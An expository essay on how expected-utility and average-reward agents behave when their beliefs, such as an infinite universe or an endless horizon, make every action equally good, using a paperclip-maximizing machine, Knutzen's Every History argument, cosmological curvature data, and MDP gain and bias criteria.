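# How agents behave when their beliefs imply that their objective cannot be affected

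## Expected utility and three ways it can fail to rank actions

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that picks actions based on beliefs and an objective, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Under the theory, each available action gets a score for how well the objective can be expected to fare if the agent takes it, and the agent should take the action with the highest score. This is useful only if the scores exist and differ, and some beliefs make them all equal. An objective is *insensitive* when the agent's beliefs imply that the objective's value is the same whatever the agent does. Philosophers have met this problem mostly in ethics, where it arises from the belief that the universe is infinite. Computer scientists have met it in the mathematics of idealized learning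 machines, where it can arise from the assumptions a machine starts with.

### The rule and its ingredients

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, sets out the theory with an umbrella. A walker can take the umbrella or leave it (the acts). It will rain or it won't (the states, which the walker does not control). Each pairing of act and state produces an outcome, and a utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Say the walker puts the chance of rain at 60%, and gives 10 to walking dry and unburdened, 5 to walking dry with an umbrella in hand, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it. In general, the expected utility of an act A is

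EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

the sum, over the possible outcomes o, of each outcome's utility times its probability if the agent does A. (Causal decision theory reads "if the agent does A" as a matter of what A brings about, evidential decision theory as a matter of what A is evidence for. Until copies of the agent come into the story, the two agree.) The rule is then to choose an act of highest expected utility, or any one of them if several share the top score. That last clause looks like housekeeping, and in ordinary problems it is.

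The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the walker's utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have a higher expected utility than taking it (4.4 against 4). The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change how the actions rank.

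*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the usual terms for describing an agent that acts repeatedly. At each time step the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses about its environment before it has observed anything. The *horizon* is the stretch of future time that counts towards the objective, which may be finite or infinite. A *discount factor* is a number below 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Without discounting, the same rewards have no finite total.

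### A machine that counts paperclips

The paperclip maximizer is a common example in this literature. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, describes it as an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts. This section uses a simpler machine that can make 0, 10 or 100 paperclips and whose utility is just the number of paperclips in existence.

Suppose the rest of the universe holds N paperclips, for some finite N. The machine's options are worth N, N + 10 and N + 100, so it makes 100. The size of N doesn't matter, because N is added to every option. The machine doesn't need to know N either. As long as its expectation of N is finite and doesn't depend on what it does, the expected values of the options still differ by the same amounts.

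Now suppose the rest of the universe holds infinitely many paperclips. Mathematicians define an infinite sum by its running totals. The running totals of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approach 2, so the sum is 2. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … eventually pass every finite number, and mathematicians write the sum as ∞ to mean only that. If ten extra paperclips are added to the front of an endless row, the running totals still pass every finite number, so the sum is still ∞. This is what "infinity plus 10 equals infinity" means. The machine's three options are therefore all worth ∞.

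Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, lists the arithmetic that results from adding a single positive infinity and its negative to the ordinary numbers:

- x + ∞ = ∞, for any finite x;
- p × ∞ = ∞, for any p above zero, however small;
- 0 × ∞ = 0;
- ∞ − ∞ has no value.

The last line is forced. If ∞ − ∞ were some ordinary number, one could subtract ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 10 = ∞ and conclude that 10 = 0. Swapping the bare symbol for Cantor's infinite cardinal numbers, which come in different sizes, doesn't help the machine. As Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, point out, a sum of two cardinals, at least one of them infinite, equals the larger of the two, so the ten paperclips still vanish. (Chen and Rubio's own proposal is a richer number system, in which infinity plus 10 really is more than infinity.)

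One could reply that the theory should exclude infinite utilities. Standard utilities are real numbers, so no outcome is infinitely valuable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes. The usual argument for maximizing expected utility is a theorem that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks gambles exactly as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. Bartha, building on an objection by McClennen, shows that several of those axioms fail once ∞ is a possible utility. Improving one of the prizes in a gamble should improve the gamble, yet a coin toss between infinitely many paperclips and none is worth the same as a toss between infinitely many and one. Better odds of the better prize should also help, yet a 99% chance of infinitely many paperclips is worth no more than a 1% chance. And if one paperclip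 is better than none and worse than infinitely many, some gamble between none and infinitely many should be exactly as good as one paperclip. No such gamble exists, because its value is ∞ if the infinite prize has any chance at all and 0 otherwise. So an agent with infinite utilities loses part of the case for maximizing expected utility, as well as its ranking of actions.

Banning infinite utilities may be reasonable for a person thinking about their own interests. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, observes that someone who turns down Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal bliss outweighs every earthly good, can say that they do not want Heaven infinitely much. An objective that adds up value over the whole world cannot avoid infinite utility this way, because the infinite total follows from the addition. The paperclip machine has such an objective. Its utility is the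 number of paperclips, so an endless row of them has infinite utility.

### Ties, missing values and missing maxima

The infinite background produces a **tie**, in which every option has a value and the values are equal. Chen and Rubio illustrate this with three coin tosses that all give infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first gives nothing, the second gives 10,000, and the third loses 10,000. All three have an expected utility of ∞, but hardly anyone would call them equally good, since the second is as good as the others on heads and better on tails.

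An option can also have an **undefined value**. Suppose the machine also dislikes staples, so that each one subtracts one from its utility. In a universe with infinitely many paperclips and infinitely many staples, its total utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The same problem arises for gambles in Chen and Rubio's coin example. If heads gives infinite utility and tails gives negative infinite utility, the expectation is undefined, even when the coin is weighted nine to one towards heads or nine to one towards tails. Expected utility therefore can't rank the two weightings, although most people would firmly prefer one of them. Some gambles with only finite payoffs also have an undefined expectation, for instance because the sum changes with the order of its terms.

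There may also be **no best option**. Suppose the machine can order any whole number of paperclips. Whatever number it names, one more would have been better. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) uses the example of a God who offers a person any finite lifespan they choose. The problem is that the menu has no maximum, which can happen even when utility has an upper bound. In a forum post, *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, an agent names any number r above zero and receives a utility of 1 − r. No option is worth more than 1, yet for any r the agent picks, half of r would have given more utility. A bound does make the problem less serious because, as Arntzenius and colleagues say, "pick a very large number" is then decent advice, since it gets the agent close to the bound. If lifespans or paperclips are valued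 one for one, there is no upper bound to approach.

The agent also can't always solve this problem by choosing the limit of the series. In a case that Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's Apple, an apple is divided into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden, which she wants to avoid above all. Eating any finite number of pieces is worse than eating one more, but better than eating the whole apple.

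When an agent finds no option better than another, the options may be tied or their values may be undefined. In a tie, the agent is indifferent and ranks the options as exactly equal. When values are undefined, the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. The usual way to tell these cases apart is the small-improvement test, which *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies to a consumer choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. If the consumer is indifferent, a slight improvement to one bundle should make the consumer prefer it. If the consumer still neither prefers one bundle nor ranks them as equal, the bundles were incomparable. The test requires a change that the agent itself counts as an improvement, so it can't be applied to the paperclip machine in an infinite universe, whose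 utility stays the same whether ten paperclips are added or a million. Incomparability does not arise in ordinary expected utility theory because, as *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) remarks, assigning a real number to every outcome makes all outcomes comparable.

### What the rule permits

When all the options tie for the highest expected utility, the rule permits any of them. Making 0, 10 or 100 paperclips is equally good by the machine's objective, so a machine that does any of these is following the theory. An observer who knew the machine's utility function and all its beliefs therefore still could not work out what it would do. That depends on a tie-breaking rule, meaning whatever picks one option when the objective ranks several as equally best, and expected utility theory does not contain one.

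The implications of undefined expected values are more open to argument. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses a choice in which one option offers a 45% chance of infinite good, a 45% chance of infinite bad and a 10% chance of a payoff of 10, while the other has the same chances of infinite good and bad but a better finite prospect. Neither option has a defined expected value, and the paper takes expected utility reasoning to permit both. Chen and Rubio say only that the theory makes no predictions about their own undefined gambles. The practical result is much the same, since the theory rules out no option in either case.

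When a menu has no best option, the machine can rank every pair of orders correctly and still have nothing to choose. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, treats a norm of choice as a function from menus to permissible options. For the norm "do the best", the function returns the maximum, or the empty set if there is no maximum. Read strictly, the norm therefore forbids every order the machine could place. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest dropping the question of what is rational and using only the ranking, on which asking for two years of life is better than asking for one. That seems sensible, but it permits every option and still does not determine which number the agent will name. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* argues that there is still a best answer, because a physical agent can carry out only finitely many policies and one of them must do best.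 The post concedes that the agent is unlikely to find it.

Designers of formal agents can rule out undefined values and missing maxima in advance. Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount weights have a finite sum, and that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step. Under those assumptions, every policy has a finite value and at least one policy is optimal. Ties can still occur, and Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which every policy is optimal for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments.

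### Certainty and near-certainty

An agent that is certain its actions make no difference is in a very different position from one that is 99.9% sure. If the machine in the finite universe is 99.9% sure that its wire press is disconnected and that it therefore can't make any paperclips, its options are worth N, N + 0.01 and N + 0.1. The differences are a thousand times smaller than before, but the order is the same, so the machine still tries to make 100 paperclips.

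This holds quite generally. Let q be the probability that nothing the agent does matters, and c the value of the world if so, with neither depending on the act. Then

EU(A) = q × c + (1 − q) × EU(A, given that actions do matter).

If c is finite and q is below 1, the first term is a constant and the factor (1 − q) is positive, so the ranking is exactly the one the agent would have if it were sure that its actions mattered. The agent does not grow gradually more listless as q rises. It behaves as if it had influence all the way up, and only at q = 1 does the ranking collapse into a tie. (If running the press used up a paperclip even when disconnected, the machine would do better to sit still, but then it would be wrong to think that nothing it does matters.)

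With an infinite c the formula gives the opposite result. For any q above zero, q × c is ∞, and so is the sum unless the other term is infinitely bad. A one-in-a-billion suspicion that the universe already holds infinitely many paperclips therefore makes all three options tie, even if the machine is otherwise certain that its press works. Bostrom uses this step to argue for what he calls infinitarian paralysis, in which all acts rank equal because no finite act changes the total value of an infinitely valuable world. His argument needs only a non-zero probability of such a world. If a repair lets the agent set the infinite term aside, the agent again acts entirely on the possibility that it has influence, however remote, as it does when c is finite. This is one way to arrive at fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff over any certain finite good.

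## Believing that the universe is infinite

Two separate arguments imply that nobody can make an infinite universe as a whole better or worse. Bostrom's infinitarian paralysis arises because a finite addition to an infinite total does not change the total. The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen's argument, which he calls Every History, is that if everything that can happen does happen somewhere, a choice adds nothing to what the universe contains. A better way of adding up infinite value might resolve the paralysis without answering Knutzen's argument.

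### Totals, averages and proportions

*Infinities In Ethics*, a wiki entry by steven0461 on the Alignment Forum, credits the paralysis argument to Bostrom and illustrates it with whales. In the example, the universe contains infinitely many whales whether someone saves the whales or lets them die.

In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) describe a donor who gives to the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, to increase the number of goldfinches in the world. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches, the donation can't increase their total number. It can still add some goldfinches without removing any, or increase the number nearby, and the donor may find on reflection that this is what they wanted all along.

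Whales and goldfinches are easy cases because they only add value. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, considers a universe with both good and bad in it, and a choice between giving a large sum to charity and using the money to set fire to a neighbour's house. His infinite terms are the endless later effects of each act, but the arithmetic is much the same for a background that nobody affects. If good outweighs bad in the universe at large, both acts have a total of plus infinity, and if bad outweighs good, both have a total of minus infinity, so the acts tie either way. If good and bad balance only on average, the running total of random gains and losses wanders up and down without limit and never settles on a number, so the acts have no totals to compare.

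An obvious repair is to measure the average, since average well-being in an infinite universe can be an ordinary number such as 3. But the average turns out to be just as immovable. Nobody can divide infinite well-being by an infinite population, so the average has to be a limit. Take a sphere of space, divide the well-being inside it, S, by the number of people inside it, N, and see what the ratio approaches as the sphere grows. Now suppose an act adds d units of well-being somewhere in the sphere. The average becomes

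(S + d)/N = S/N + d/N.

With d = 50 and ten billion people in the sphere, the act raises the average by five billionths. With 10²⁰ people, it raises the average by 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. As the sphere grows without limit, d/N shrinks to zero, so the act does not change the average for the whole universe. Schwitzgebel gets the same result for the ratio of good effects to bad ones, and it holds for any proportion defined this way, such as the share of people who are happy. Measuring only how bad the worst-off life is doesn't avoid the problem if infinitely many other lives are equally bad.

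Rules that compare two worlds place by place can rank charity above arson when the rest of the universe is the same either way, but they don't give one overall number for how good each world is.

### Every History

Knutzen's argument in *Every History* (2024) combines two hypotheses about finite histories. A finite history is the whole course of events in some bounded region, such as one the size of the observable universe. The *every history hypothesis* is that the universe contains every finite history that the laws of physics allow. The *powerlessness hypothesis* is that nothing anyone does affects which finite histories are actual. Knutzen takes no view in the paper on how to add up infinite value.

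Knobe and colleagues, whose paper contains an earlier version of the argument, reach the every history hypothesis partly by counting. They argue that quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinct histories in a finite region over a finite time, because a description of the region stops being well defined if it is too fine. They estimate that the observable universe has 10 to the power of 10¹⁵⁰ possible histories, whereas an infinite universe has infinitely many regions of the same size.

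Counting alone shows only that some history must repeat infinitely many times. Showing that every history with nonzero probability occurs also requires a probability argument. If a history has probability p of unfolding in any given region, and the regions are independent, the chance that it is missing from all of n regions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million history, this is about 37% after a million regions and about 0.005% after ten million. The chance approaches zero as n grows, though a smaller p means that more regions are needed. The calculation assumes that matter fills space more or less evenly and that starting conditions vary at random from region to region, and Knutzen states both assumptions. Histories that break an exact conservation law have zero probability and never occur.

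Knutzen's argument needs only histories that closely match ours up to a moment of choice and then diverge, so it doesn't depend on exact repetition. For example, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in our history and the First World War followed, but in another history someone just like him doesn't shoot and there is no war. Some options may be so foreign to a person's character that no copy would take them, so Knutzen restricts the claim to options that are live for the agent. One could object that there might be large gaps between histories. Perhaps the history closest to ours is one in which the Cambrian explosion of animal life never happened, so nobody like Princip exists to choose differently. Knutzen answers that some mechanism would then have to keep particles from moving in ways that produce closer histories, and that we have no reason to believe such a mechanism exists.

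The less familiar half of Knutzen's argument concerns powerlessness. Suppose someone called Ayumi needs help and a passer-by can easily give it. Across the universe, copies of the passer-by meet copies of Ayumi, and two thirds of them help. The ratio of helpings to refusals is two to one whether or not this passer-by helps. Knutzen says that deep physical laws explain the ratio, and that the local choice doesn't. He grants that helping makes a *local* difference, since this Ayumi is better off, but says it makes no *global* difference, meaning a difference to the moral quality of the world as a whole. He calls the choice self-locating because it settles which kind of history the passer-by is in without affecting which histories there are. The same would be true if only 95% of the possible histories occurred, because nobody could change the pattern of those either.

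Suppose someone finds a satisfactory rule for ranking infinite worlds. It might include the Pareto principle, on which a world is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Helping Ayumi is better for her and worse for no one, so the rule ranks it above walking on, which ends the paralysis. Knutzen accepts this for the sake of argument but still sees a problem for what he calls impersonal consequentialism, the view that ethics is about promoting value as judged from no particular place, or from what Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". From that point of view, the same histories occur whatever the passer-by does, and it is hard to see why it should matter which of them is the passer-by's own.

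Knutzen's larger example is human extinction. In some histories humanity dies out in the late Pleistocene, in others in the 22nd century, and in others it lasts for billions of years and spreads through the cosmos. If all of these histories happen anyway, an impartial observer seems to have no reason to care which one is ours.

### Is one's own act part of the pattern?

The passer-by belongs to the pattern, though, and it seems odd that a part could change while the whole stays fixed. If nine of ten people in the same position have already decided, six to help and three to refuse, the tenth determines whether the proportion of helpers is 7 in 10 or 6 in 10. The laws of physics govern these ten decisions just as they govern the decisions in an infinite universe, yet the tenth person still changes the proportion. Among a million people, one decision changes the proportion by one part in a million.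 Among infinitely many, it changes nothing, for the same reason that one act could not change the average, which is that the proportion is a limit and a single case doesn't affect a limit. Knutzen's argument therefore depends much more on the infinite number of copies than on the appeal to physical law.

Whether the world as a whole stays the same then depends on how one describes it. The list of kinds of history that occur, and their proportions, are the same whatever the passer-by does. But a complete map of the universe, with an entry for every place, would show Ayumi either with help or without, and the rest of the map would stay the same apart from the consequences of that one act. Knutzen's conclusion follows if the value of a world depends only on the list and the proportions, but not if it depends on the map. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must hold that it depends on the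 map, since the principle implies that a change at a single place can make a world better.

When the passer-by helps Ayumi, no distant copy of the passer-by refuses to help as a result. Ayumi is better off than she would otherwise have been, and no one in the distant regions is worse off. The idea of a self-locating choice can also mislead here, by suggesting a fixed stock of histories in which anyone who takes a helping history leaves a refusing one to somebody else, so that nothing is gained overall. No such stock exists in the physics. A defender of impersonal ethics can therefore say that this Ayumi matters because she is a person, wherever she is, and that the passer-by should help her because she is the one within reach. I think this answers Knutzen's challenge for anyone who cares about individuals, but not for someone who cares only about the overall distribution of good and bad.

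Both the argument and this reply assume that the passer-by's choice has no bearing on what the copies do. Knobe and colleagues make the assumption explicit by adopting causal decision theory. On evidential decision theory, the agent's choice is evidence about what infinitely many copies will choose, so the agent seems far from powerless.

### Smith's nihilism and value "around here"

The philosopher Quentin Smith argued in a 2003 essay that nothing people do matters morally if the universe is infinite. *Two Challenges to Moral Nihilism* (Almeida, 2010) sets out his argument. Smith holds that everything has some value, even empty space, and that values add up. He takes astronomical evidence, including the 1998 observations of distant supernovae, to show that space and future time are both infinite, so the total value of the universe is infinite too. He defines an act as morally indifferent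 if the total is the same whether or not anyone performs it. Since no human act can change an infinite total, every human act is morally indifferent, a result Smith calls moral nihilism. He also infers that nobody has a right to life and that persons have no intrinsic dignity. Almeida notes that the premise about empty space is stronger than Smith needs, because weaker utilitarian assumptions lead to similar conclusions.

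Almeida argues that Smith's premises contradict each other. He imagines infinitely many walls on a two-mile road, each thinner than the last and each worth at least one unit of value, with nothing else of value in the world. A bulldozer drives along the road and destroys them all. By Smith's reasoning, each demolition leaves the total value unchanged, so the value at the end should equal the value at the start. But no walls are left at the end, so there is no value left.

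I don't think this argument works. Removing any finite number of walls leaves the world as valuable as the original. But there is no last wall, so the chain of equally valuable worlds never reaches the world with no walls. Removing all the walls makes an infinite difference to the total even though removing any one makes none, much as eating all of Satan's apple is ruinous though each piece is harmless. Smith's claim was about acts with finite effects, so this argument doesn't refute it.

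In Almeida's other case, infinitely many people start in hell. The first stays for one second, the second for two seconds and so on, and each then goes to heaven forever. At every moment infinitely many people are in hell and only finitely many are in heaven, yet every life is good on balance, and Almeida counts the world as infinitely good. The case raises a puzzle about whether to add up value by moments or by lives. It doesn't show that one person can change an infinite total, because the improvement comes from the contributions of infinitely many people together.

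A simpler response is to reject the conclusion and infer that the argument contains a mistake. Knutzen calls his reply to nihilism "Moorean", after G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics that he was surer of having hands than of the premises of their arguments. Knutzen thinks it much more likely that some step in the argument is mistaken than that our reasons to help people in need are illusory. His reply doesn't identify the mistaken step, but Smith's definition of indifference is an obvious candidate. It treats making no difference to the total as making no moral difference, and anyone who thinks that helping Ayumi matters for Ayumi's sake will deny that.

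Knutzen argues that nobody can promote value in an infinite world as a whole, so principles that tell people to promote value have to mean value "around here". The area can be very large, up to the whole part of the universe that we could affect. He finds a similar move in David Lewis, who believed that all possible worlds exist and favoured an ethics concerned with our own. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, reach much the same practical conclusion for a different reason. They argue that there are reasonable ways of extending total-based ethics to infinite worlds, and that many of them let an agent who can affect only a finite part reason as if only that part existed. They derive the local focus from the rule for comparing worlds, whereas Knutzen thinks an ethical theory must supply it separately.

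Many ordinary concerns are local. Knobe and colleagues mention a woman who wants to go jogging herself, and who is not comforted that infinitely many people like her are out running. A father who comforts his crying daughter cares about her, however many other girls resemble her. A concern for uniqueness is more vulnerable. If every history occurs, an art collector who prizes a painting as the only one of its kind in existence is wrong, although it may still be the only one within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs. Knutzen adds that if we should help people out of respect for them, the size of the universe seems irrelevant to that reason.

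### How open the question of size is

Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite. The most direct evidence concerns the curvature of space, which cosmologists describe with a number, Ω_k. If Ω_k is negative, space is closed like the surface of a sphere, and therefore finite. If it is zero, space is flat, and if it is positive, space is open and curved like a saddle. Bostrom (2002) points out in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that flat and open universes are both infinite and contain infinitely many planets, if space has the simplest overall shape. The measured value is close to zero, and Schwitzgebel thinks the most straightforward interpretation is that space is infinite. The alternatives are that space has an edge, for which there is no evidence, or that it closes up on itself, for which he thinks there is little.

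Recent measurements lean in different directions:

- The Planck satellite's 2018 data on the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, give −0.0106 ± 0.0065. Khlopov, Krasnov and Novák (2026), in *New results concerning the curvature of the Universe*, describe this as consistent with flat space, but report that the data favour a closed universe more clearly if one leaves out the measurements of gravitational lensing.
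- Adding galaxy data from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, shifts the result towards an open universe. In *SPT-3G D1* (2025), the combination of DESI with two ground-based microwave telescopes gives 0.0051 ± 0.0017, three standard deviations from flat.
- *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) finds a preference of 1.9 to 2.4 standard deviations for an open universe. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds about 2.4, which drops below 2 with a different analysis of the microwave data. DESI's own data, without the microwave background, are consistent with flat space.
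- *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026), published in September, uses a more purely geometrical method based on supernovae and galaxy surveys, and its main data combinations also lean towards open.

None of this comes near the five standard deviations that physicists usually want before they announce a discovery. More precise data may not settle the matter either, because a large enough sphere is indistinguishable from flat space. Khlopov and colleagues argue for a closed universe mainly on theoretical grounds. They cite a theorem that flat and open universes of the standard kind must have singularities unless they violate a certain energy condition, and they appeal to their own theory of quantum gravity, which works only in a closed universe. Theirs is a minority view, and the second argument won't persuade anyone who doubts their theory.

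Even a perfect measurement of curvature would not settle whether the universe is infinite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a misconception that flat space has to be infinite. In some old video games, a character who leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left. Such a screen is flat and finite, and three-dimensional space could be too. Flat space has 18 possible topologies, and Einstein's equations give little or no help in choosing between them because they describe only local behaviour.

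Astronomers can look for signs of such a shape. If the distance around the universe were short enough, the microwave background would contain pairs of circles with matching patterns. Searches have found no convincing pairs. Researchers infer that the shortest path around the universe from our position is at least about 98.5% of the diameter of the sphere from which the radiation reaches us. This limit applies only to our position, and in some flat shapes the shortest path from elsewhere could be a sixth as long. Copi and colleagues think that future data could extend the search to roughly 1.2 diameters. Even then, these tests could not detect a finite universe that closed up on a much larger scale.

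Inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the very early universe, provides a more theoretical reason to believe that the universe is infinite. In the version that Knobe and colleagues describe, an unstable high-energy state of space drives the expansion and decays at random times in different places. Wherever it decays, an "island universe" like ours begins, while the space between islands keeps inflating and makes room for more. An outside observer would see each island grow at its edges forever. The inhabitants would count the decay at every point of the edge as the same big bang, and for them space would already be infinite. A single island is therefore enough for every history to occur.

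In a paper first circulated in 2003, Knobe and colleagues call the resulting ensemble of regions "unquestionably real". That was too strong, because the ensemble follows from a theory about what lies beyond anything anyone has observed. Copi and colleagues note that discovering a detectably finite universe would imply that inflation didn't last very long.

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Knutzen includes this interpretation among the theories that would make the every history hypothesis true, and it would do so even if space were finite. However, as Knobe and colleagues acknowledge, the reality of the other branches is controversial. Many-worlds gives less support to infinitarian paralysis, because the branches have weights that add up to 1. If the value in each branch counts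 in proportion to its weight, the total is a weighted average, which can be finite.

### What a literal maximizer would conclude

According to Knobe and colleagues, believers in "total happiness" need to revise their views radically if they really cared about the total, but only need to reword them if they cared about causing more happiness than they prevent. A machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence has no such choice, because it has no underlying goal that a better wording could capture.

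The Moorean reply does not help the machine either. A person whose premises imply that nothing matters can treat that as evidence against one of them, because the person was already confident that helping others matters. The machine has no source of information about what is worth doing other than its utility function. A person can reject Smith's definition of indifference as bad ethics, but for the machine the definition just describes that function. If the machine is sure that there are infinitely many paperclips, ranking its options equally is correct by its own objective, and it has no mistake to find.

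How confident the machine must be that the universe is infinite before it becomes indifferent between its actions depends on what it maximizes. If it maximizes the total number of paperclips, any non-zero probability is enough, and current evidence certainly allows that. If it maximizes the average number of paperclips per galaxy, the average in an infinite universe can be finite but is the same whatever the machine does. The machine therefore acts entirely on the possibility that the universe is finite, where a hundred paperclips raise the average by a minute amount. It would become indifferent only if it were completely certain that the universe is infinite, and no measurement of curvature or search for matching circles could justify that certainty.

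A machine that wants every possible design of paperclip to exist somewhere has nothing left to do if it is certain that every history occurs. If it has any doubt, it will work on the designs that might be missing. An objective that counts only the paperclips within the machine's reach avoids this problem, because neither the infinite total nor the distant copies count toward it.

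## Infinite time horizons and endless postponement

Endless time can make a total reward infinite even when the universe is small. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to run forever and receives a reward of 1 for every day on which it fills a box with paperclips. Its total reward is infinite whether it works every day or one day in ten. The sum diverges because of the machine's own output, rather than because of things beyond its reach as in an infinite universe, and the machine still controls how fast the reward comes in. An obvious fix is therefore to rank policies by their rate of reward instead of their total.

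### Average reward and its blind spot

Planning theory usually describes an agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The environment is always in one of several states, and the current state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is *stationary* if its choice of action depends only on the current state, and not on the date or the earlier history. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe two standard ways of avoiding infinite totals. One is to discount later rewards. The other, which Ronald Howard examined in 1960, is to maximize the average reward per step, or *gain*:

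g = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) × E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the expected value. If there are finitely many states, every stationary policy has a finite gain. The machine that works every day has a gain of 1 and the machine that works one day in ten has a gain of 0.1, so the first machine again ranks higher.

But the gain depends only on the long run. Compare a plan that loses a million units over its first year and then earns 1 a day forever with a plan that earns 1 a day from the start. After T days, for any T beyond the first year, the costly plan has averaged

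(T − 365 − 1,000,000)/T = 1 − 1,000,365/T.

The average reward for the plan with the bad patch is about 0.90 after ten million days and 0.999 after a billion, and it approaches 1 as T grows. Both plans therefore have a gain of exactly 1, and an agent that maximizes average reward is indifferent between them. A bigger loss or a longer bad patch would make no difference, provided both were finite. Rewards during any finite period don't affect this objective, as long as the agent can still reach the same long-run rate afterwards.

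*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) adds that the order in which rewards arrive has no effect on the gain. This is true if only finitely many rewards change places, but rearranging infinitely many can change the average. A reward of 1 on every second day, with zeros in between, averages ½. If the same rewards are moved to days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, with zeros on all other days, the average is 0.

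Sometimes average reward can't distinguish between any of the options. In *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021), Dewanto and Gallagher use a two-state example from a textbook by Martin Puterman. Whatever the agent does in the first state, it eventually reaches the second, where it loses 1 per step forever. Every stationary policy therefore has an average reward, or gain, of −1, so all of them are optimal by this criterion.

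The policies still differ before the agent reaches the second state. The following rewards reproduce all the values that Dewanto and Gallagher give. One action gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the second state immediately. The other gives a reward of 5 and moves it there with probability ½, so an agent that keeps choosing it stays in the first state for two steps on average. Both policies collect an expected reward of 10 in the first state, but the agent that keeps choosing the second action starts losing reward one step later on average, so it avoids an expected loss of 1.

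### Bias: the head start

The *bias* of a policy measures this kind of difference. It is the total amount by which the rewards exceed the policy's own gain, starting from a given state:

h = lim (T → ∞) E[(r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + … + (r_T − g)].

In the two-state example, leaving at once has a bias of 10 − (−1) = 11. An agent that takes the fives earns 5 − (−1) = 6 more than the gain on each of an expected two steps, so its bias is 12. The plan that loses a million in its first year has a bias of −1,000,365, and the plan that earns 1 a day throughout has a bias of 0.

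A policy is *bias-optimal* if it has the highest possible gain and, among the policies with that gain, the highest bias from every state. Gain takes priority because a policy that earns more reward per step eventually accumulates more in total, whatever its bias. In another of Dewanto and Gallagher's test environments, the bias-optimal policy has a gain of 4 and a bias of −1. Two other policies have positive biases, but their gains are at most 1.33, so their total reward eventually falls behind and the gap keeps growing.

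Bias can matter even in states that the agent keeps returning to. Dewanto and Gallagher go too far when they say in their survey of the criteria that gain is enough when every policy keeps returning to every state. Suppose a machine can run fast, which earns 1.5 per step with a ½ chance that the next step is a repair, or slowly, which earns 1.25 with a ¼ chance of a repair. A repair takes one step and earns nothing. On average, a fast machine works for two steps between repairs and earns 3 over three steps, while a slow machine works for four and earns 5 over five. Both have a gain of 1, and both return to each state forever. But if they start in working order, the fast machine has a bias of 1/3 and the slow one 1/5, so in the long run the fast machine's expected total stays about 0.13 ahead.

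### Sharper criteria

Gain and bias also appear when one discounts rewards and then lets the discount factor γ approach 1. According to an expansion that David Blackwell published in 1962, the discounted value of a stationary policy is

V = g/(1 − γ) + h + (terms that vanish as γ approaches 1).

With γ = 0.999, each unit of gain adds 1,000 to a policy's discounted value and each unit of bias adds 1. Gain dominates more as γ approaches 1, but bias still determines which of two policies with equal gain is better. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) uses this to define a policy as bias-optimal if the gap between its discounted value and the best possible discounted value shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that the same policies satisfy an averaged form of the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals of reward.

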